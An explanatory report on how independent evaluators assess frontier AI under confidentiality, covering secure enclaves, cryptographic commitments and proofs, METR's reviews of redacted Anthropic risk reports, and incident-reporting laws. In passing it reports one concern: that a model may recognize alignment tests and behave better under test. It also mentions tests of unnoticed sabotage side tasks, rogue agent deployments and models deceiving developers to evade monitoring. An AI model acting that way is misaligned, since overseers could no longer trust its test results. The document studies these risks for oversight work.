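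Changing who pays evaluators would help only partly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator would then no longer depend on a single company for payment, but each company could still refuse to give it access. The Forum also belongs to the companies under assessment, so an independent board would have to choose the evaluators.

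Standard terms would help more with access. SecureBio has adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe it as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. If an evaluator reports these facts, readers can better judge what may be missing. When the terms are confidential, as in OpenAI's excerpt, the evaluator needs the company's consent to report them and should ask for it before signing. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can. A company could then no longer get a better report by hiding its worst records, although it could still decline the audit.

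Funders should also support some experts who sign no confidentiality agreements. They would know less about unreleased models, but they could criticize a company, or an evaluator's report on it, without asking permission.

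## Testing without either side revealing its secrets

An evaluator can't easily check a company's promise not to train on its test questions. The evaluator could keep the questions private by running the model itself, but only if the company hands over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received a readable copy of frontier weights to protect a test. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

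Secure enclaves and cryptography let each side check some of what it would otherwise have to take on trust.

### Running a test in a secure enclave

An enclave runs a program on data that the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize a genuine chip's signature. A test has five steps:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with software that both have examined. The software has no remote login, since anyone who could log in could alter the program later.
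2. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against the software it examined.
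4. If everything matches, the company uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, each over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave sends the agreed output, such as a score, to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The third step works only if the parties know which software produces which hash. Ideally anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise a matching hash shows that the software is the same as last time, but not what it does.

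Approving the code is harder because the company's program for running the model and the evaluator's scoring method may both be trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave. This protects the test questions well against theft, but is a weaker defense against a company that wants to cheat, because hidden arithmetic could still make the tested model behave better than the version customers get.

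Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, but their security is less certain. Trask and colleagues reason that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to see inside. But in October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost under $1,000. With the right key, a dishonest party could forge an attestation. The machine would therefore be safer in a building that neither side controls.

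The rented software can also add companies that both sides must trust. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat demonstration on Nvidia's H100, the first AI chip with an enclave mode. Users still had to trust Microsoft, because its cloud ran closed-source code on the machine.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with other people's private data, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation between two organizations. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The largest version of GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). UK AISI supplied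 five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

Each side first published a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and an H100 in Microsoft's cloud ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% preparing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call.

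The trial is decent evidence that two organizations can operate the procedure, but it shows little about whether they would trust it, because neither had anything to lose. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not protected anyone's real secrets. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally hide. The test also ran on a single chip. A frontier model needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. The test also used only five questions, which is too few to measure a model's safety.

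Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on one H100 GPU. The auditing nonprofit AVERI tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff read and judged the model's answers, but Google could read neither the prompts nor the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore.

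The technical report gives no scores, but it openly describes the gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its code to use only functions from the agreed list, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Nobody outside Google can rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The arrangement therefore protects AVERI well against questions slipping into training data by accident, but much less against Google deliberately trying to read them. An independent cloud and an independent verifier would fix part of this without new science.

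NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' secrets. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips, which models with trillions of parameters would require.

### Fixing the questions in advance

An evaluator can keep its test secret from the company and still prove that it did not change the test. It does this by publishing a commitment, a hash that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.

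Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark into one file and adds a long random number. It runs the file through SHA-256, a standard public hash function, and gets 64 characters, say 5e1b…c07a, which it publishes on March 1. On March 10 the company's model fails, and the company suspects that the evaluator swapped in questions it knew the model would get wrong. A referee whom both sides trust runs the file through the same function and gets 5e1b…c07a again, which shows that the evaluator has not changed the file since March 1.

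If the evaluator had altered even a comma, the referee would have gotten a completely different hash. To cheat, the evaluator would have needed to prepare two files with the same hash in advance. That would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

The random number stops the company from guessing the contents. If the evaluator had committed only to the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, the company could use a laptop to hash all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible answer keys in seconds and find the one that matches. With a long secret number in the file, the company would have to guess that too.

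The evaluator can also set up the hashes so that it can later reveal one disputed question and keep the rest secret. It hashes each question with its own random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that a question was in a set of 1,000, the evaluator reveals the question, its random number and ten other hashes, because ten rounds of pairing are enough for up to 1,024 questions.

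Even with commitments, an evaluator could publish hashes of five different tests and later reveal whichever one gave the result it wanted, so both sides should sign a single hash before testing begins. The company should commit to its weights at the same time, so that a later auditor can tell whether two tests used the same model. A commitment can show that a test wasn't changed, but not that it was a good test.

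### Proving an answer without showing the model

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the evaluator that a particular answer came from the committed model, without revealing the weights. The commitment alone does not show that the company used those weights to produce the answer.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The company rewrites the model's computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and intermediate results. It must then answer random challenges, which it could almost never do correctly if any equation were false. Extra random values keep the answers from revealing the weights.

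Checking a result with random challenges can take far less computation than repeating the work. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices *A* and *B* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C*, one can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes only three million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for the 31-bit primes that some systems use. Systems for language models use more elaborate checks that work on commitments, so the evaluator never sees the matrices.

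Checking a proof takes little work, but producing one takes the company much more work than running the model. *DiFR* (November 2025) called such proofs impractical, citing the overhead of earlier systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Xia and colleagues both timed zkLLM, a 2024 system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports on a new system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

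| Source | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, on a 2025 system | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds for each token | Yes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI*, on zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Xia and colleagues, on zkLLM | 7 billion | 48 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering part of the computation | Yes |
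| Solberg, on Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

These times are not directly comparable because the hardware differs and some newer systems prove a whole text at once instead of starting again for each token. FlashProve's default proof also checks only one new token at the end of each 1,024-token passage. Recent systems can still be slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large on ordinary processors.

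Even so, cost no longer rules out these proofs for moderately large models. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A test with 1,000 questions of that length would cost about $64 and take one chip 26 hours. But a company with secret weights should not use Sable in its present form, because Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs, or 20 such tests, would reveal the weights. These systems also have not been shown to handle long tests of AI agents, since Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens.

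A more awkward problem is that most of these systems prove the behavior of a simplified copy of the model. Companies run their models with floating-point numbers, which computers round slightly differently from one run to the next, while the proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. These differences are small enough for many purposes, but they could matter in safety tests, which often look for rare answers. The cleanest solution is for the company to serve the whole-number version to its customers too.

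*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* random samples find an error with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. Ten samples would almost certainly catch a company that swapped in a cheaper model and got half of the computation wrong. They would catch an error in 1% of the computation only about a tenth of the time, and a company might need to change only a few words to hide a dangerous answer.

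None of this hides the questions from the company, because the company runs the model and makes the proof. To test with secret questions, the evaluator would still need an enclave or would have to use each question only once.

### Answers that can be checked but not read

For some weapons questions, the correct answer is much more dangerous than the question. An evaluator can store such answers the way websites store passwords. The test file contains each question with a hash of the correct answer, and the tester hashes the model's answer to see whether the hashes match. Someone who steals the file gets the questions but cannot simply read the answers.

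Someone who has only the hash can still guess the answer. Suppose the answer is one of a million plausible chemical names. Even if the evaluator uses a slow hash function that takes a second per attempt, one processor could try them all in under 12 days, and 100 processors could do it in less than three hours. The method suits answers that are short, exact and very hard to guess, so it doesn't work for most explanations of how to do something.

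The tester also learns from a match that the model's answer is right. If the answer contained a nuclear secret, the match would confirm it, which US rules forbid. An agency could do the matching on its own classified computers and release only the total, or it could avoid factual answers, as NNSA did when it labeled invented prompts as harmful or benign.

### The lesson of warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a sealed device that analyzes the measurement and shows only a green or a red light. In August 2000, US scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to a Russian delegation on a real plutonium weapon component. It checked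 six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Britain and Norway later designed another together, even though Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not lawfully share design information with it.

The hard part was getting both sides to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows green whatever is in the container. The inspector would like to take the device apart after it has measured a warhead, but the host can't allow that because secret data may remain inside.

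One answer is for the host to supply several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the others home to dismantle. If the host tampers with one device out of ten, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector uses it for the measurement. If the host tampers with more than one, the inspector will dismantle at least one of them. With *n* devices, the host's chance of success is therefore at most 1/*n*, provided that the inspector would recognize the tampering.

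That is a large assumption to make about modern electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975, partly because a chip designed so long ago is unlikely to contain a trap meant for warhead inspections. An AI evaluator has to use modern chips such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, because no chip from the 1970s can run a language model. The evaluator can still choose at random among several machines. It can also test the same enclave first with a public model whose answers it already knows, which would expose crude tampering with the results.

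In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed keeping secret information out of the measurement. The host preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of a real warhead's radiation pattern. A matching warhead then brings every detector to the same level, so the inspector sees only a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design. This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

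No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify warheads. Much of the reason is political, but this still suggests that a working prototype may not lead to routine inspections soon.

### What these tools leave open

A test in an enclave shows how one set of weights behaved, but the company may be using a different set. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes recording results in a public registry. A customer whose model also runs in an enclave could then check that the model's hash matches the audited one. Microsoft already runs a service with a published policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). This could work well for public products, but it does not cover copies that employees run on ordinary machines. Any update to the model also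 changes the hash, so a company that updates weekly would need 52 tests a year to keep its registry entry current.

Enclaves are also better suited to fixed tests than to exploration. An evaluator looking for unexpected behavior has to read the answers and decide what to try next. An enclave can allow this if the company agrees, as Google did with AVERI, but the company then can't see the conversation, so it can't check the evaluator's judgment. If the company disputes a finding, the evaluator has to reveal at least the exchange that led to it.

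Repeated tests can leak secrets even if the enclave works perfectly. Suppose a company may test as many versions of a model as it likes and receives the number of refusals each time. It can submit a version that behaves as before but refuses every prompt containing the word "plutonium". It can then use the rise in refusals to estimate how many such prompts are in the test. After trying a few dozen words this way, it would have a fair idea of the subjects covered.

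The evaluator could extract secrets as well. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 32 gigabytes at one byte each, so extracting them in 1,000-byte reports would take 32 million reports. Limiting the output size therefore protects the weights well, but a smaller secret, such as the number of layers, fits in a single report.

Adding random noise to results gives a little protection. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that combined an enclave with noise and hid any result below five. At the pilot's setting, including or excluding one record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7. A count would typically be off by only one or two, which hardly matters in a test of 1,000 questions. But the factors multiply, so after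 ten such results the guarantee weakens to a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Noise also does little to hide a broad pattern, such as 40 questions about plutonium. Limiting the number of runs is simpler and probably more effective.

The two sides also have to decide who receives the result. In the 2024 trial it went only to the researcher who started the test, and the system that Google used can send it to one party or both. The company can hide a bad result if nobody else receives it, but it can't make repairs if only the evaluator sees the result. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off before the test finishes, so the agreement should require a record of every run that starts, including those that never produce a score. A regulator receives nothing unless the parties or the law name it as a recipient before the test begins.

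## Redacting and publishing an outside assessment

Secure enclaves suit tests that produce a score, but a company's case that its model is safe is mostly written argument. Before publishing it, the company may remove passages on subjects such as training methods or security. Readers can see that text is missing, but not whether the company removed a trade secret or the weakest part of its argument. An outsider who has read both versions can tell them whether the missing passages matter without revealing what the passages say. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports since October 2025.

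### Four questions about a redaction

In February 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The draft included the passages that Anthropic planned to remove before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which came out in March, asks four questions about them:

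- Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much?
- Justification: do the company's public reasons fit the material?
- Balance: is the trade-off between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency reasonable?
- Materiality: do the missing passages bear on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed five passages and explained each gap in a footnote, citing "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for the fifth. METR accepted the four intellectual-property labels, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons", so that readers would have known the passage probably also concerned Anthropic's own defenses.

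METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the downside of releasing part of one passage would have been fairly small. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognize Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better during them. Most of METR's evidence for that objection was public, so readers could judge the objection for themselves.

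METR first used the four questions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

| Question | METR's answer in October 2025 | METR's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small cuts on data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Both reasons (misuse and commercial sensitivity) fit | The labels fit, but one should also mention operational security |
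| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage |
| Materiality | Two cuts mattered: the growth in computing behind Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it | No large influence on the conclusions |

The two redactions that mattered in 2025 removed information that had helped METR judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but asked it to describe what was missing. The public report therefore disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, but left out the number.

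METR also published a list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but could not publish the answers. The list is still useful because readers can see what METR thought to ask. METR had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and it acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the review.

### Evidence that was never in the report

During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR could publish some of what it learned. For example, METR disclosed that Anthropic's AI scan for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power had failed on 4% of its training environments. Anthropic had given those a basic human review. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report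 suggested. That made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

Other answers from Anthropic stayed private. METR had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained, and METR withdrew its objection, but readers do not learn the explanation.

METR did not check whether Anthropic should have included any of this private material in its report. A review of redactions covers only what a company wrote and then removed, so a company can avoid a visible redaction by never mentioning the subject. The next report METR reviewed, on whether AI could automate research and development, had no marked redactions. It still relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR again did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

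Anthropic used a survey of 16 of its employees as part of its evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers suggesting that it might do so within three months. Anthropic contacted them again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its May review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The error was in Anthropic's summary of the survey, so METR repeated it in March despite having read all the redacted text.

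METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The most reassuring answer available in the survey was that the model had less than a 50% chance of reaching the threshold within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% could give the same answer. The survey's title and wording also suggested it was meant to rule the danger out.

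METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had done so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Stating both judgments helped readers see that the conclusion was probably right even though the argument for it was weak. The case also shows a danger for models that a company uses only internally, since they have no record of public use to make up for a weak report.

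METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one based on the report it first received and one based on the revision it expected. METR recommends the version based on the original. After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from the March review. Readers who saw only the version based on the revision would think Anthropic's first draft was better than it was.

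### Control over the reviewer's text

The reviewer's text can contain secrets too. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic could redact METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In March, METR reworded one minor objection because the original wording revealed too much about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic made no redactions in May.

Anthropic could also veto publication of either review. But it let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people who knew about a review might have noticed if it never appeared. That made the veto much less useful for hiding something. METR still wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

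Some later work was still subject to the veto. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but made no redactions, and that they themselves had not changed any conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

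Anthropic had a different kind of control over METR's September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) notes that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers therefore know that Anthropic may have influenced the wording, but they can't see what changed. Marking redactions is more honest than publishing text that the company may have softened without showing the edits.

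### When most of the evidence is missing

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The evaluators would study safety information that Anthropic could not make public, then publish their evidence and conclusions.

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

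Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one. The published part of the evidence came mainly from a score that combines many benchmarks. METR's main analysis of this score gave a speedup of about 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

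Readers can roughly gauge the effect of the unpublished evidence by comparing the two estimates. The published evidence pointed to about 1.9 and all the evidence to about two, so the unpublished evidence does not seem to have changed METR's central estimate much. It could still have included strong evidence in both directions that roughly canceled out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have increased disagreement. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without making it public.

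Redaction can hide a company's doubts as well as its data. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible as a best guess but sounded more certain than Anthropic was. The US rules on tear lines prohibit this kind of change, and AI companies could adopt the same rule without disclosing trade secrets.

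Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The Frontier Risk Report

The reviews of Anthropic's reports start from a document that the company wrote. In late 2025, METR planned a second kind of review, in which it would periodically assess whole companies and combine the results into a public report on the industry (METR, 2025). METR ran a pilot between February 16 and March 16, 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

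METR describes a process with four main steps:

1. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test the strongest models they had in-house and read those models' raw reasoning text. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. It could have a fact removed or made anonymous.
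4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval, and it made minor changes in response to their comments.

The companies therefore controlled the facts but not the conclusions. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers could then assume that a finding without such a note did not depend on important hidden evidence.

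METR itself decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark each one. It also acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies made it slower to challenge redactions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

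Anonymizing a fact is often better than removing it, because policymakers still learn that a problem exists. But if a report says that one of four companies lacks some protection, readers cannot tell which company to press to fix it, and the other three also come under suspicion.

| What a company may want to hide | Reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
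| A sensitive fact | The company can remove it. Readers see a mark if it was in the company's report, but may see nothing if it was only in a private answer. | The company can remove it. Readers find out only if METR considers it highly relevant. |
| Its name beside an embarrassing fact | It cannot, because each review covers one named company. | METR can make the fact anonymous. Readers see the fact but not the name. |
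| An unwelcome conclusion | The company can veto the whole review. People who knew about the review could notice. | It cannot veto the report, but it can leave before approving any facts. Readers cannot tell. |

The reviews of Anthropic's reports showed readers more clearly where something was missing. The Frontier Risk Report better protected METR's conclusions, but only those about companies that stayed until the end. An assessment could do both by marking redactions and giving the evaluator the right to publish its conclusions. The terms of METR's November assessment came close to this, but they did not stop Anthropic from withholding most of the important evidence.

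### How silent exit biases the record

METR let companies leave the pilot silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. Because approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn.

Suppose ten companies start such an assessment and four of them have a serious weakness. Three of the four read their private reports and leave. One sound company also leaves because its staff are too busy. The public report then covers six companies, of which one has the weakness:

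| | Companies | With the weakness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| In the public report | 6 | 1 | 17% |

Even if every sentence in the report is true, readers will think the weakness is less than half as common as it is. If the fourth company with the weakness also leaves the next year, the weakness will disappear from the record and the industry will seem to have fixed it.

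Publishing just the number of companies that started would help a great deal. Readers would know that four had left and that anywhere from none to all four might have the weakness, so the true total would be between one and five out of ten. The range is wide, but it includes the right answer, and 17% is close to the bottom of it.

Nothing METR has published suggests that a company left the pilot, but the pilot's rules would have kept a withdrawal hidden. Readers therefore can't tell why a company such as xAI is absent. METR might not have invited it, or it might have declined or withdrawn.

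There is a reasonable argument for silent exit in a pilot. A company that cannot leave quietly may refuse to start, and then never receive a private report that might help it fix the problem. But although silent exit helps the company and its own safety work, readers of the public report can't tell that a company left. Once assessments become routine, the evaluator should at least publish how many companies started. Some companies would probably object, because there are so few frontier developers that people might guess which one had left.

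### Checking a redacted report

Someone who has only the public version of a report or review can ask:

- Has anyone outside the company read the full version? If not, the company's description of what it removed is only its own word.
- Does a mark show where each passage is missing, with a specific reason? "Confidential" is too vague. "Details of training methods" gives a reviewer something to confirm or dispute.
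- Does the reviewer say whether the missing material affected the conclusions, and in which direction? The most useful statement is what the reviewer would have concluded without it.
- Does the public version keep the company's own doubts and confidence levels?
- What did the reviewer not check? Look especially for private answers, evidence the company never put in its report, and summaries of data that the reviewer did not see.
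- Who could edit or block the reviewer's text, and would anyone have noticed if they had?
- Is there an earlier version? Objections that disappeared between drafts show what the company fixed only after an outsider complained.
- How many companies started the assessment, and how many are in the report? If the report gives only the second number, its totals may leave out the worst cases.
- Which models does it cover, and as of what date? METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It came out on November 5, 16 weeks later.

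## Reporting incidents to regulators and warning other companies

METR reads a company's unredacted reports only when the company invites it. After an incident, a company has more reason to keep outsiders away, so legislators in California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. Companies can also warn each other directly, as banks do about hackers. Two incidents in July 2026, in which AI agents attacked real targets, showed that little of this reporting and warning works as intended yet.

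### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
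- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

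The report goes to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. It must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

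New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments aligned its definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Incident reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*) and opened a registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

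The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports and calls for far more information than the American laws do, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

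| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The four kinds of incident above; summaries of internal risk assessments | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
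| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Under the code, 2 days (infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity), 10 (death) or 15 (other harm), then updates and a final report |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline in the code |
| Redaction | Allowed in published documents, with an explanation | The same | Published summaries may omit sensitive material |
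| Who may see it later | Governor, legislature, federal government, state agencies | Any government body the office chooses | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
| Protection | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt, even after the office passes it on | Legal duty of confidentiality on officials |
| Summary for legislators | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | None specific to these reports |

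The two states' redaction rules apply to what a company publishes, such as its safety framework, but not to the incident reports it files. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can therefore check an old redaction, much as METR checked Anthropic's.

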